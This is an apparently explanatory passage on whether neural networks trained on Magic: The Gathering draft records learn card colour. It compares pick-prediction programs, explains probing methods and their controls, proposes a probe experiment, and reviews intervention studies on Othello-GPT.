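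Troha found these few exceptions by eye, so they can't be used to estimate how often colour and drafting habits diverge. But they support the critic who insisted that a card is blue because of its mana symbol. The drafts record how people use a card, which for most cards in this set corresponds closely to its colour. Scapeshift is an exception. A human drafter who takes it without intending to play it still knows that it is green, but the drafts alone give a network little basis for placing it among the green cards.

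### Predicting picks from a table of pairs

The same paper tests how well counts of pairs can predict what people pick. Its program BayesBot has no layers and does not go through the gradual training that a network needs. It stores one number for each ordered pair of cards, and it gets these numbers by counting. Let n(i,j) be the number of times a player had card i in the pack while already holding card j, and t(i,j) the number of those times the player took card i. BayesBot gives each card in the pack the score

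score(i) = sum over all cards j in the pool of log( t(i,j) / n(i,j) )

and picks the card with the highest score. At the first pick there is no pool, so it uses a second table, which records how often people took one card before another when a pack contained both.

BayesBot, which uses a table of counts without any colours, matched human picks almost as often as DraftsimBot, the program that Draftsim's users draft against. On 21,590 drafts that had not contributed to BayesBot's counts, BayesBot agreed with the human pick 43.35% of the time and DraftsimBot 44.54%. DraftsimBot has the colours of all cards, an expert's rating of each card's strength from 0 to 5, and hand-written rules for combining them. For example, once it has settled on two colours, it adds 2 points to the rating of every card in those colours. BayesBot had the advantage that its counts came from the same population of users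 as the test drafts.

BayesBot is a useful comparison for Witten's claim because it suggests that a program can make matching picks without understanding colour. It very probably prefers blue cards when its pool is blue, since people with blue cards took blue cards more often, but nothing in it represents blue. The program only looks up numbers in a table and adds them. The rows for two blue cards will resemble each other, so a person could sort the rows and find the colours, but the program doesn't do this.

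BayesBot's score also does not make the best possible use of pair counts. Each number in the sum combines the general strength of card i with how well it goes with card j. With 20 cards in the pool, the sum counts the strength of card i 20 times, so strength weighs as heavily against fit at the end of a draft as at the beginning. Human drafters, by contrast, shift from strength towards colour as their pool grows. A better formula based on pairs might therefore perform better, so the gap between BayesBot and a network does not measure what the network has learned beyond pairs.

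### NNetBot and its two accuracies

The paper's network, NNetBot, has a similar design to Witten's. Its input is the 265 card counts for the pool, and it has three dense layers, each as wide as the input. The input doesn't include the pack, so the network scores all 265 cards, and a final step discards those that aren't in the pack.

This design would make it easy to test whether the network matches colours. One could enter a pool of ten blue cards, without a pack, and count how many of the 50 highest-scoring cards are blue. The paper reports only how often the network agreed with humans overall, at each stage of the draft, and for cards of different strength.

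The paper's table of results gives NNetBot's accuracy as 48.67%, but the section on its training gives 64.7%, and about 64.5% for preliminary runs. The paper describes both 48.67% and 64.7% as accuracy on the test data and does not explain the difference. The forced pick at the end of each pack, which any program gets right, cannot account for it, because leaving out all three forced picks from the 45 would lower 64.7% only to about 62%. Later papers quote 48.67%.

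NNetBot was ahead of BayesBot by 5 points or by 21, depending on which of the two figures is used. Neither lead is much evidence that the network learned colour. NNetBot has about 281,000 weights, four times the 70,225 numbers in BayesBot's table, so it could have stored every pair of cards separately and still had enough weights left to balance strength against fit more sensibly.

### A network that places cards in a space

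Bertram and colleagues used the same drafts and the same split into training and test data, but their network, SiameseBot, turns any set of cards into a point in a space with D dimensions. The set can be a whole pool or a single card, which the network receives as a one-hot code of 265 numbers. To choose from a pack, SiameseBot picks the card whose point is nearest to the pool's point.

Each training example consists of a pool, the card that a player added to it, and a card from the same pack that the player passed up. If a, p and n are the points for these three, the training procedure tries to reduce the triplet loss:

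L = max( d(a,p) − d(a,n) + m, 0 )

Here d is the straight-line distance and m is a margin, which Bertram and colleagues set to 1. If the chosen card is 0.8 away from the pool and the rejected card is 1.2 away, the loss is 0.8 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.6, and training moves the points to reduce it. The loss reaches 0 once the rejected card is at least 1 farther from the pool than the chosen one.

This procedure almost forces cards of one colour to cluster. The cards that people choose for blue pools must all be near the points for those pools, and therefore near each other. A red card that people reject for the same pools must be further from those points. If the loss for one such choice is 0, the rejected card is at least 1 further from the pool than the chosen card, so by the triangle inequality the two cards are at least 1 apart.

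The design has a flaw at the second pick, when the pool is a single card. That pool and the card have the same point, so a second copy of the card would have a distance of 0 and rank above every other card in the pack. SiameseBot was least accurate at this pick, and Bertram and colleagues suspect that this flaw is the reason.

With 256 dimensions, SiameseBot agreed with the human pick 83.78% of the time, and with only two dimensions it still reached 53.69%. These are the results on the Core Set 2019 drafts:

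| Program | Information about colour | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| RandomBot (picks at random) | None | 22.15% |
| RaredraftBot (picks the rarest card) | Card colours, to break ties | 30.53% |
| BayesBot | None | 43.35% |
| DraftsimBot | Card colours and rules for using them | 44.54% |
| NNetBot | None | 48.67% |
| SiameseBot, 2 dimensions | None | 53.69% |
| SiameseBot, 256 dimensions | None | 83.78% |

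The highest figure needs some caution. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2024), in *Learning With Generalised Card Representations for "Magic"*, later trained a network of the same general kind on 5 million picks from another set, Kamigawa: Neon Dynasty, which reached only 67.80% with one-hot codes. Brian Ward (2026), in *DraftFM*, reports 66–71% for models trained and tested on the same set. Those drafts came from people playing on Magic's official online platform, whereas Draftsim's users never played a game with their decks and could display expert ratings while they picked, so their picks may have been more predictable. But NNetBot used the same Draftsim data and scored well below 66–71%, which is hard to reconcile with the highest figure.

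In the 2024 experiment, when the network received each card's printed features, including its colour, its accuracy on cards it had trained on was 67.76%, practically the same as with one-hot codes. So for predicting picks within a familiar set, colour labels added nothing that the network could not learn from the picks.

The two-dimensional SiameseBot gives better evidence of shared structure than the 256-dimensional one. It has only two numbers per card, too few to record every pair of cards separately, and it always picks the card nearest to the pool on the resulting flat map. It still predicted more than half of the picks, so the cards must have been arranged systematically. Colour is an obvious candidate for the basis of that arrangement, but card strength also accounts for part of the success.

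Accuracy improved strongly up to about 32 dimensions and stopped improving at 128. Four dimensions are enough to keep five colours equally far apart, and a fifth could represent each card's strength. The gains beyond five dimensions must therefore come from finer distinctions, such as themes within a colour or peculiarities of single cards.

### What the coloured plot shows

Bertram and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the 256-dimensional network in two dimensions and coloured each point by the colour of its card. The cards formed clear clusters by colour, arranged like the arms of a star around the point for the empty pool. Stronger cards were nearer to the centre. This fits the training procedure, because the pool is empty at the first pick and the cards that people prefer then have to be close to its point.

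Two-colour cards lay between the clusters of their two colours. Bertram and colleagues find this reassuring, because such cards are relevant to drafters of both colours. It also suggests that the network does more than sort cards into five separate groups. But the clusters form a star with five arms, which has only five gaps between neighbouring arms, and Magic has ten colour pairs. The plot therefore cannot show every two-colour card between its colours, even if the network arranges them all correctly.

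The method behind the plot, t-SNE, sacrifices much of the geometry to keep neighbours together. It first converts the distances in the original space to numbers p(i,j), which are high for close neighbours and almost 0 for all other pairs. It then computes similar numbers q(i,j) for points on a page, in proportion to 1/(1 + distance²), and moves the points to minimise

sum over all pairs of p(i,j) × log( p(i,j) / q(i,j) )

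Two cards that were originally close but end up far apart on the page add a lot to this sum. For two cards that were originally far apart, p is almost 0, so placing them a moderate or a great distance apart makes little difference. The method also adjusts what counts as close to suit each point's surroundings, so a loose cluster and a dense one can look the same size. The sizes and arrangement of clusters, and the gaps between them, are therefore poor evidence about the network.

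Bertram and colleagues warn that t-SNE starts from random positions, so its plots vary between runs. The two black clusters that are separate in the published plot were more connected in other runs with the same settings, and changing the settings altered the picture even more. Some white cards also lay far from the rest in the plot. When Bertram and colleagues grouped the cards in the original space with k-means, these cards were sometimes grouped with the other white cards, so at least part of the separation came from the plotting.

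They also compared each card's distance from the empty pool on the page with the true distance, and found a Kendall correlation of 0.62. This is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, the plot therefore correctly shows which of two cards is nearer to the empty pool in about 81% of cases. This is accurate enough for a general impression, but not for conclusions about single cards.

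Some small clusters outside the star may still be real. Bertram and colleagues suggest that these clusters contain weak cards, which people take late and only if the colour suits them. These cards would be close to others of their colour and very far from the empty pool. Khakhalin's remark about Naturalize and Smelt points to a similar effect in the raw counts.

Despite these problems, the colour clusters are unlikely to be an accident. Neither the network nor t-SNE was given the cards' colours, and t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbours together, would be very unlikely to sort unrelated points into five colours by chance. If the embeddings contained no information about colour, a card's nearest neighbour would share its colour only about one time in five. The plot is good evidence that one could read most cards' colours from their embeddings, although the paper gives no count, such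 as how many cards have a nearest neighbour of the same colour in the full space.

Because the points in the plot are painted by colour, a viewer naturally interprets the clusters as colours, although most of them could equally be groups of cards that belong in a deck of a given colour. The two readings differ for cards like Sarkhan's Unsealing and Scapeshift. Both are in the set that SiameseBot learned, so their positions could be checked. If Scapeshift is far from the green cards, the network has arranged cards by use and not by mana cost. The paper does not mention either card in its discussion of the plot.

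The clusters are also limited evidence of how the network works internally. The plotted numbers are SiameseBot's final output, and it makes its pick by comparing the distances between them. The arrangement therefore clearly matters for its decisions, but it is also largely a restatement of them. A network of this design that has learned to choose blue cards for blue pools must put the blue cards near each other. Witten's network doesn't have to do this, because it has room to store the pairs of cards individually. The SiameseBot plot makes colour clusters in Witten's network more plausible, but confirming them would require examining that network.

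### Piece values in chess

A similar experiment with chess shows both the appeal and the weakness of such readings. Rabii and Cook (2021), in *Revealing Game Dynamics via Word Embeddings of Gameplay Data*, applied word2vec to 250,000 games from the website Lichess. They rewrote each move as a short line of words for the player, the piece, the start and end squares, and events such as a capture or checkmate. The language has only 36 words, and word2vec gave each one a list of five numbers. The input included the names of the pieces but not their values, which chess players commonly count as nine pawns for a queen, five for a rook, and three for a bishop or knight.

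Rabii and Cook then measured how similar each piece's list was to the list for "Checkmate", on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Piece | Similarity to "Checkmate" | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 0.722 | 9 |
| Rook | 0.714 | 5 |
| King | 0.612 | 4 |
| Bishop | −0.019 | 3 |
| Knight | −0.216 | 3 |
| Pawn | −0.943 | 1 |

The order agrees with the usual values. Six pieces have 720 possible orders, and two of these match because bishop and knight are equal, so the probability of a match by chance is 1 in 360. Of ten further runs with a tenth of the data and different random starting values, seven gave the same order and the other three only swapped king and rook.

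It recovered only the order, however. The queen and the rook have almost the same similarity, although their values are 9 and 5. The king's place is also doubtful, since most experts give it no value, and Rabii and Cook had to look for writers who rate it at 4. They chose "Checkmate" as the point of comparison because they expected it to involve valuable pieces, so the similarities may only reflect which pieces move when a game is about to end. Queens and rooks often deliver checkmate, while pawns make most of their moves long before. Moving late in the game is related to value, just as sharing a pool is related to sharing a colour, but a piece could be active late without being worth more.

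### Newer drafting models

Research on more recent drafting models has improved predictions but has not examined what the networks learn about colour. Many of these models are also unsuitable for testing whether networks learn colour without labels, because colour is part of their input. Ward's DraftFM receives each card's colours and mana cost along with an encoding of its text. Rigaux and Kashima (2026), in *Predicting Drafted Deck Strength for "Magic"*, also use the card's text, including its cost, to predict how many games the finished deck will win. They report how well the predictions rank the decks, but do not analyse colour in the embeddings. *UrzaGPT* (2025) describes language models fine-tuned to draft, and the ordinary text used to train them before fine-tuning may well have included information about Magic's colours.

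Ward mentions testing a model by giving it the same pack with different pools. He points out that this reveals an association the model has learned, not how owning a card affects a human drafter. He reports no such result for colour.

There seems to be no published probe or intervention on a drafting network. *AI solutions for drafting in Magic* contains neither, and the same is true of Bertram and colleagues, Rigaux and Kashima, and Ward. Ward does describe two recent programs suitable for probing, Daniel Brooks's statistical-drafting models and Philipp Czerner's puder. Both identify cards only by their position in a list, as Witten's did, and agree with human picks about 70% of the time. A probe for colour would need only their stored numbers for each card and a public list of card colours.

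## How can one test whether colour is encoded inside the network?

The usual test is to fit a probe that predicts a card's colour from the numbers a drafting network has stored for it. In Witten's network, one could use the 512 numbers in the card's pool column of W₁, the first layer's table of weights. If *h* is this list, a linear probe computes five scores, one for each colour:

scores = A h + b

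The probe then predicts the colour with the highest score. The table A contains 5 × 512 numbers and b contains five, so the probe has 2,565 numbers to fit. An experimenter labels some of the cards with their colours, and a standard procedure adjusts A and b until the predictions match the labels. The drafting network has already finished training and doesn't change during this, so the colour labels affect only the probe.

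### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

A probe should be scored on cards that the experimenter did not use to fit it. On the cards used for fitting, a probe can pick out the blue ones even from the raw one-hot codes, which contain no information about colour. It only needs a weight of 1 at the position of every blue card and −1 at every other position, and it would do just as well if the experimenter had assigned the colours at random.

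A probe can give each of 250 cards the desired score for blue using almost any 250 lists of 512 numbers, one list per card. It must satisfy 250 equations, and it has 512 weights to adjust. This always works unless one card's list is an exact weighted sum of the others, which practically never happens in a network whose weights started at random.

Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out how many points a linear boundary can separate in general. Let S(N,d) be the number of ways of dividing N points into two labelled groups that a linear probe with *d* weights, including the constant, can tell apart. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof of the formula, which adds the points one at a time. For some of the existing divisions, a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point.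 A tiny shift of that boundary then puts the point on either side, so the old division produces two new ones. Every other division produces only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so there are S(N,d−1) divisions of the first kind, and

S(N+1,d) = S(N,d) + S(N,d−1)

A single point can be in either group, which gives a count of 2 to start from. Repeating the step leads to

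S(N,d) = 2 × [C(N−1,0) + C(N−1,1) + ... + C(N−1,d−1)]

With four cards and two numbers per card, *d* is 3 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible divisions. If the cards form a square, the probe cannot produce the two divisions that group opposite corners together. When N is no larger than *d*, the bracket contains every term and adds up to 2^(N−1), so the probe can produce all 2^N divisions. Witten's network is well within this range, with 250 cards and 513 weights.

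The formula also gives the number of cards needed for a meaningful fit. When there are twice as many cards as weights (N = 2*d*), a linear probe can produce exactly half of all possible divisions, and Cover calls this number of cards the natural separating capacity. A probe with 513 weights would need 1,026 cards, about four times as many as the set contains. The two-dimensional SiameseBot, by contrast, stored only two numbers for each of 265 cards, so a straight line can produce only 69,962 of the roughly 6 × 10⁷⁹ possible divisions. If a line on that two-dimensional map separated the blue cards from all the others, it would be strong evidence that the network encodes colour, even without further cards to test it on.

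### What a held-out card adds

For larger networks, the probe has to predict the colours of held-out cards, which were not used to fit it. A perfect fit does not determine these predictions. In an earlier report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), Cover calls a new point ambiguous if boundaries that fit all the old points can put it in either group. If all separable divisions are equally likely, the probability that a new point is ambiguous is S(N,d−1)/S(N,d). With N = 160 fitted cards and d = 513 weights, this ratio is 1, so for every held-out card, some perfectly fitting probe predicts blue and another predicts not blue.

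A probe's success on held-out cards depends on two things that Cover deliberately left out of his calculation. Points in the same category bunch together, and training procedures tend to put the boundary midway between groups. Standard fitting procedures penalise large weights, so the weights for each colour are a weighted sum of the fitted cards' lists. Apart from the constant, a held-out card's score for blue is therefore a weighted sum of its inner products with the fitted cards. The score is high if the card's list resembles those of the blue cards.

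Testing the probe on held-out cards makes the one-hot codes useless. The inner product of two different one-hot codes is 0, so only the constants in b are left, and the probe predicts the same colour for every held-out card. If the five colours are equally common, it is right 20% of the time.

An untrained network does no better than chance, on average. Its lists are set at random, without any information about colours, picks or decks, so swapping the lists of a blue card and a red one would give another network that was just as likely. Passing the lists through the later layers doesn't help, because those layers are random too. If a probe gets well over 20% of held-out cards right once the network has been trained, the information must have come from the drafts.

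The test can detect a very weak trace of colour. Suppose, for example, that each card's list is the sum of a random part of length 1, left over from the start of training, and a colour part of length 0.2, shared by all cards of that colour, and that the colour parts of different colours are at right angles. Two blue cards then have an average similarity of about 0.04, on a scale where identical lists score 1. The similarity of unrelated random lists of 512 numbers typically differs from 0 by about 0.044 by chance, so one comparison can't reliably show whether two cards share a colour. But averaging the lists of 32 blue cards cancels most of the random parts. A probe that compared each held-out card with five such averages, one for each colour, would be right more than nine times in ten.

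A simpler test, which needs no fitting, is to count how often a card's nearest neighbour has the same colour. In this example, with 40 cards in each colour, the colours would match about two times in three, compared with one in five by chance. The count is less sensitive to weak traces of colour than the averages are, so a result near one in five would not show that colour was absent.

### Networks that pass without training

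In language research, probes often do well even on untrained networks, which is why the literature on probing contains so many warnings. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used probes to predict whether a word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. The probes' input was the list of numbers that ELMo, a language model, produces for each word in the context of its sentence. A linear probe was right for 97.2% of words on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. It was still right for 96.3% when an untrained network replaced both layers.

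The untrained network received ELMo's stored list of numbers for each word, which is built from the word's spelling, and passed on enough of it for the probe to recognise the word. Most words in the test sentences had also occurred in the sentences used to fit the probe, so the network did not have to learn anything about grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example that a probe can learn to label "walk" a verb without using anything the language model has learned about verbs.

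Images contain even more information about colour before any training. Much of the frame in a photograph of a blue Magic card is blue, so random weighted sums of its pixels will usually differ from those of a red card. A probe on an untrained image network could therefore learn to tell the two apart, even on cards that the probe was not trained on. A card's serial number has no such connection with its colour.

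But an experimenter can accidentally turn the drafting test into the easier kind by having the probe predict the main colour of a whole pool and holding out pools instead of cards. The 250 card counts go into a layer of 512 units, which preserves nearly all the information in the counts even if its weights are random. The probe can therefore learn each card's colour from thousands of labelled pools and then predict the main colour of new pools of the same cards, so even an untrained network would pass. To prevent this, the test pools would have to contain only cards that appear in none of the pools used to fit the probe.

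### Random labels and the cost of memorising

Hewitt and Liang use a control task to guard against memorising. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to encode these labels, so the probe can get them right only by memorising them. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

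Their linear probe reached 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its 0.1-point gain on the real labels is therefore weak evidence that it found more information in ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6, with accuracy on the real labels at 97.2%. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

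Control tasks are still in use. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents selectivity as the answer to the worry that high accuracy reflects the power of the probe. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels cannot be recovered from a network's numbers. If a list of these numbers identifies a word, a sufficiently capable probe can attach any label to that word. The paper's own type of probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

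In the drafting test, every card's list identifies the card, so a probe would score 100% on the fitted cards with either real or random labels, and the selectivity would be 0. On held-out cards, a probe can only guess random labels. Hewitt and Liang point out that accuracy on a control task can't exceed the share of test words that also occurred in the fitting data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. That share is zero for held-out cards, so holding out cards already prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising. The random labels are still useful for showing how high a probe can score by luck.

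Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure instead how much effort a probe needs. They imagine two people who both have the network's lists, while only one of them has the labels and has to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Sending a label to which the probe gives a probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. In the version they call online coding, the sender transmits a first portion of the labels without using a probe. Both people then fit the same probe to that portion and use its predictions to shorten the next one, and so on. If *K* is the number of possible labels and the first portion contains *t* of them, the total is

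length = t × log₂ K + sum over the later labels of −log₂ p(label)

A probe that learns a simple rule from a few examples shortens the message needed to send the labels, whereas one that memorises needs more bits for each new label. On ELMo's lists of numbers for single words, a large probe was right for 93.7% of the real labels and 96.3% of the random ones. Judged by accuracy, the random labels would seem better encoded, but their message took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real labels. Voita and Titov tried ten probes. Eight were more accurate on the random labels, but all ten gave a shorter message for the real ones.

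With 200 cards in five equally common colours, sending the labels without a probe takes 200 × log₂ 5, or about 464 bits. One-hot codes cannot shorten this. Suppose that a drafting network arranged its cards so well that, after 25 labelled cards, the probe gave each new card's true colour a probability of 0.8. The first 25 labels would take 58 bits and the other 175 would take 56, for a total of 114. This total supplements the probe's accuracy because it also reflects how few labelled cards the probe needed.

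A Magic set has only a few hundred cards, whereas a language researcher can fit a probe on hundreds of thousands of words. This is a reason to prefer a linear probe. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that larger probes need more data and may learn the task themselves.

### Searching without colour labels

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews these safeguards and adds that a probe can only test for a property that somebody has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance. It is a second network that takes the numbers from one layer of the network under study, passes them through a much wider layer in which only a few units may be active at once, and learns to reproduce the original numbers. Researchers hope that each unit of the wide layer will respond to something recognisable, such as blue cards or Merfolk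 in a drafting network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual scores show that such units reflect learning. They fitted sparse autoencoders to language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. Another language model then explained what each unit responded to, and a score measured how well the explanation predicted when the unit would be active. In many settings the trained and random models scored similarly, especially the larger models. The scores came close to chance only when the experimenters gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred.

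In later layers, units in the trained models responded to more varied words, while those in the random models mostly kept responding to one or a few. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of a unit's activity over words. The same measure would suit a drafting network. A unit that responds to a single card has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to 50 blue cards has log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. With Heap and colleagues' usual settings, a layer of 512 units would be expanded into a wide layer of 32,768, more than 100 for every card in the set. In an untrained drafting network, many of these units would probably respond to one card each. They would be easy to explain but would give no information about colour.

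Sparse autoencoders may distinguish trained networks from random ones more clearly when the training data comes from games. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which sparse autoencoders extracted meaningful structure considerably better from trained networks than from random ones. But a probe is still the more direct test for colour, because colour is known in advance.

A task can also be too easy to show much about which method is better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study on probing, reports one task on which all the listed scores lie between 0.991 and 1, and another on which they range from 0.551 to 0.856. Colour in Magic might be as easy as the first task if the drafts separate the cards so clearly that every sensible method classifies nearly all of them correctly. A test should therefore include some difficult cards.

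### A proposed test for a drafting network

The following design is a proposal, not a reported result, and its card counts are invented. It would suit Witten's network or any other that identifies cards only by number.

Suppose a set has 200 single-colour cards, 40 of each colour. The experimenter sets aside the colourless and two-colour cards, along with those whose printed colour differs from that of the cards they usually appear with. The remaining cards, say 190, go into five groups of 38 with the colours spread as evenly as possible. Cards that share a small theme, such as a creature type, stay in one group. Otherwise the probe could get a held-out Merfolk's colour right because the card resembles other Merfolk. The experimenter fits the probe on four groups, predicts the colours in the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been held out once. Any choice about the probe, such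 as how strongly to penalise large weights, must use only the four fitted groups.

Guessing would get an average of about 38 of the 190 cards right, with a standard deviation of 5.5. A score of 57, or 30%, would be more than three standard deviations above that average. The experimenter should still measure the effect of luck directly by shuffling the colours among the cards and rerunning the whole procedure, perhaps 1,000 times. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeated its shuffled control ten times and took the mean, which is enough to estimate an average score but not to show that a result is rare.

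Shuffling can also control for card strength. If the white cards in a set are strong, a probe can identify them better than chance even if the network encodes only strength. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so one control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. For cards, the experimenter would shuffle colours only among those that people pick about equally early. The shuffled labels then keep any link between colour and strength, and the probe has to predict the real labels more accurately than the shuffled ones.

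The experimenter would also run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on a copy trained on altered drafts. Belinkov describes experiments similar to the second test, in which researchers trained a model on data where the probed property made no difference to the task. Probes could sometimes detect the property anyway. To alter the drafts, the experimenter would keep the real packs but replace every human pick with one that depended only on the general popularity of the cards on offer. The copy could learn which cards are strong, but grouping them by colour would not help it predict the picks. If the probe still found colour in this copy, the colour information would have to come from card strength or from how the packs were put together.

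The most important comparison is with a method that needs no network. For each card, the experimenter takes its row of lifts with all the other cards, computed from the same drafts, and fits the same kind of probe to these rows. The probe's accuracy shows roughly how much about colour a simple method can recover from the draft record. Belinkov recommends an upper point of comparison like this one as well as a lower one. A second version would use BayesBot's pick rates, which also account for the cards that people passed up.

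Finally, the experimenter could probe several stages of the network by entering a one-card pool with an empty pack and recording both hidden layers and the 250 final scores. If the network stored its pairs of cards individually, the columns of W₁ might look random while the final scores still resembled a row of the lift table. Colour would then be readable only from the output, which is not enough to count as encoded. Repeating everything on ten networks with different random starts would show whether the result was typical.

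The main results on the ordinary held-out cards would have these meanings:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The trained network scores well above 20%, and the untrained and altered copies about 20% | The network encodes colour or something closely related, which it learned from human picks |
| The altered copy also scores well above 20% | The probe is partly reading strength or the make-up of packs |
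| The network and the lift rows both score about 20% | There are too few drafts, or colour had little influence on them |
| The lift rows score high but the network about 20% | The record contains colour, but the network does not encode it in a form a linear probe can read |
| The network and the lift rows score about equally high | The network encodes colour about as clearly as the pair counts do |
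| The network scores clearly higher than both rivals | The network has combined the evidence in a better way than simple counts do |

In the fourth case, a slightly more flexible probe would be worth trying, with the same controls, because a failed linear probe shows only that no linear rule fitted to those cards was enough. In the fifth, the network would have learned nothing beyond co-occurrence, but it would still have turned a long record of picks into an arrangement from which one can read each card's colour.

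The two-colour cards provide a harder test. The probe has never been fitted on such a card, but its two highest scores should be for the card's two colours. There are ten possible pairs, so guessing would succeed one time in ten.

The cards that the experimenter set aside at the start would show which property the network encodes. These are the cards whose printed colour differs from the colour of the cards they have the highest average lift with. Core Set 2019 has only a few obvious candidates, such as Scapeshift, the green card that people took without intending to play it, so the test would need drafts from several sets. A probe fitted on ordinary cards then predicts the colours of these exceptions. If its predictions usually match the colour of the cards they are drafted with, the network encodes something like "belongs in a green deck", and the probe scores well on ordinary cards because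 that property usually agrees with the mana symbol. If its predictions usually match the printed colour, the drafts must contain some information about printed colour that average lift doesn't capture. For example, people who take Scapeshift for their collections might still take it slightly more often when they are playing green.

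## Do networks trained on board games use the hidden properties they encode?

Even if a probe can read colour from a drafting network's internal numbers, the network may not use that information to choose cards. Nobody seems to have tested this for drafting, but researchers have tested it for Othello and chess by changing a network's internal numbers and checking how its moves change.

A small example shows why encoding a property is not the same as using it. Suppose a layer has two units, one for a card's colour (1 for blue, −1 for red) and one for its strength, and the network computes

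score = 0 × colour + 3 × strength

A probe would read the colour perfectly, but changing the colour unit would not affect the score. Real networks can easily contain such unused information, because a wide layer passes on most of its input whether or not later layers use it. A probe may also succeed because the property is correlated with another that the network does use, such as card strength.

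To test for use, an experimenter runs the network on an ordinary input up to a chosen layer, whose numbers form a list *h*. The experimenter then replaces this list with

h′ = h + αd

Here *d* is a direction taken from a probe, such as its weights for "red" minus its weights for "blue", and α sets the size of the change. The input stays the same, but the network completes its computation from h′, and the experimenter compares the output with what it should be if the property had changed. Almost any large change to a layer will alter the output, so the output has to change in the way expected from the change in the property. The usual baseline is the output without the edit, scored against the same expected output.

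### Othello from lists of moves

Othello suits this test because its rules determine exactly what should change. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

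*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed using game records to test whether language models keep track of a board, but it relied on the models' predictions. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) also examined the internal numbers of a transformer called Othello-GPT, which they trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. An Othello game starts with four discs on the board, so its record is a list of up to 60 squares, each identified only by a number. Like Witten's card numbers, these numbers carry no information about what they stand for, not even which squares are neighbours. The network never received the board, the rules or the colours of the discs.

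After each move, Othello-GPT predicts the next one. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still just 0.02% on games that began with the fourth.

They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty from the 512 numbers that a layer produces after each move. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong for only 1.7% of squares at the trained network's best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network. Linear probes did much worse on the trained network, with an error of at least 20.4% at every layer. Their error on the first layer of the untrained network was 26.7%.

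The failure of the linear probes was a problem because a more flexible probe might work out the board by itself. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same caution. The untrained network partly answers this concern, since it also passes on information about the moves, but the same kind of probe could not reconstruct the board from it. The trained network may still have computed only part of the board, with the probe working out the rest.

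For the intervention, Li and colleagues chose a disc and edited the layer's numbers until the probe read the opposite colour. Since the probe was not linear, they could not use one fixed direction. They computed which small change to the numbers would bring the probe's reading closest to the desired board, made that change, and repeated the procedure. If *p* is the probe, B′ the board with the disc flipped and L the error of the probe's reading, each step is

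h ← h − α × ∂L(p(h), B′)/∂h

Editing a single layer was not enough. A transformer's later layers also use the numbers stored for earlier moves, which the edit leaves unchanged. In an example from Li and colleagues, the next layer changed the flipped disc back to its original colour. They got the best results by editing five layers in succession, from the fourth to the last.

The researchers compared the network's predictions with the N legal moves on the edited board. They took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. These two numbers are always equal, so each wrong move adds 2 to the count. Over 1,000 positions, the count averaged 0.12 with the edit and 2.68 without it, so the edited network got about one move wrong in every 17 positions.

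In another 1,000 cases, the edit produced a board that no legal game can reach. The average error was even lower, at 0.06, compared with a baseline of 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network used the information that the edit changed, because the training games cannot have included examples of what follows such a board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The researchers chose to label discs black or white for the probes, but a different labelling described the network better. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) examined the same trained network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. A black disc is then "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with at most 75.0% with black and white.

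A short calculation explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, then

colour = m × t

A linear probe adds up weighted numbers and cannot multiply two of them. If one plots *m* against *t*, the four possible cases form a square, with black at two opposite corners and white at the other two. No straight line can separate the colours in this arrangement, as in Cover's four-card example. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, so Li and colleagues' successful probe probably worked out the colour itself, by combining the turn with the network's record of whose disc it was.

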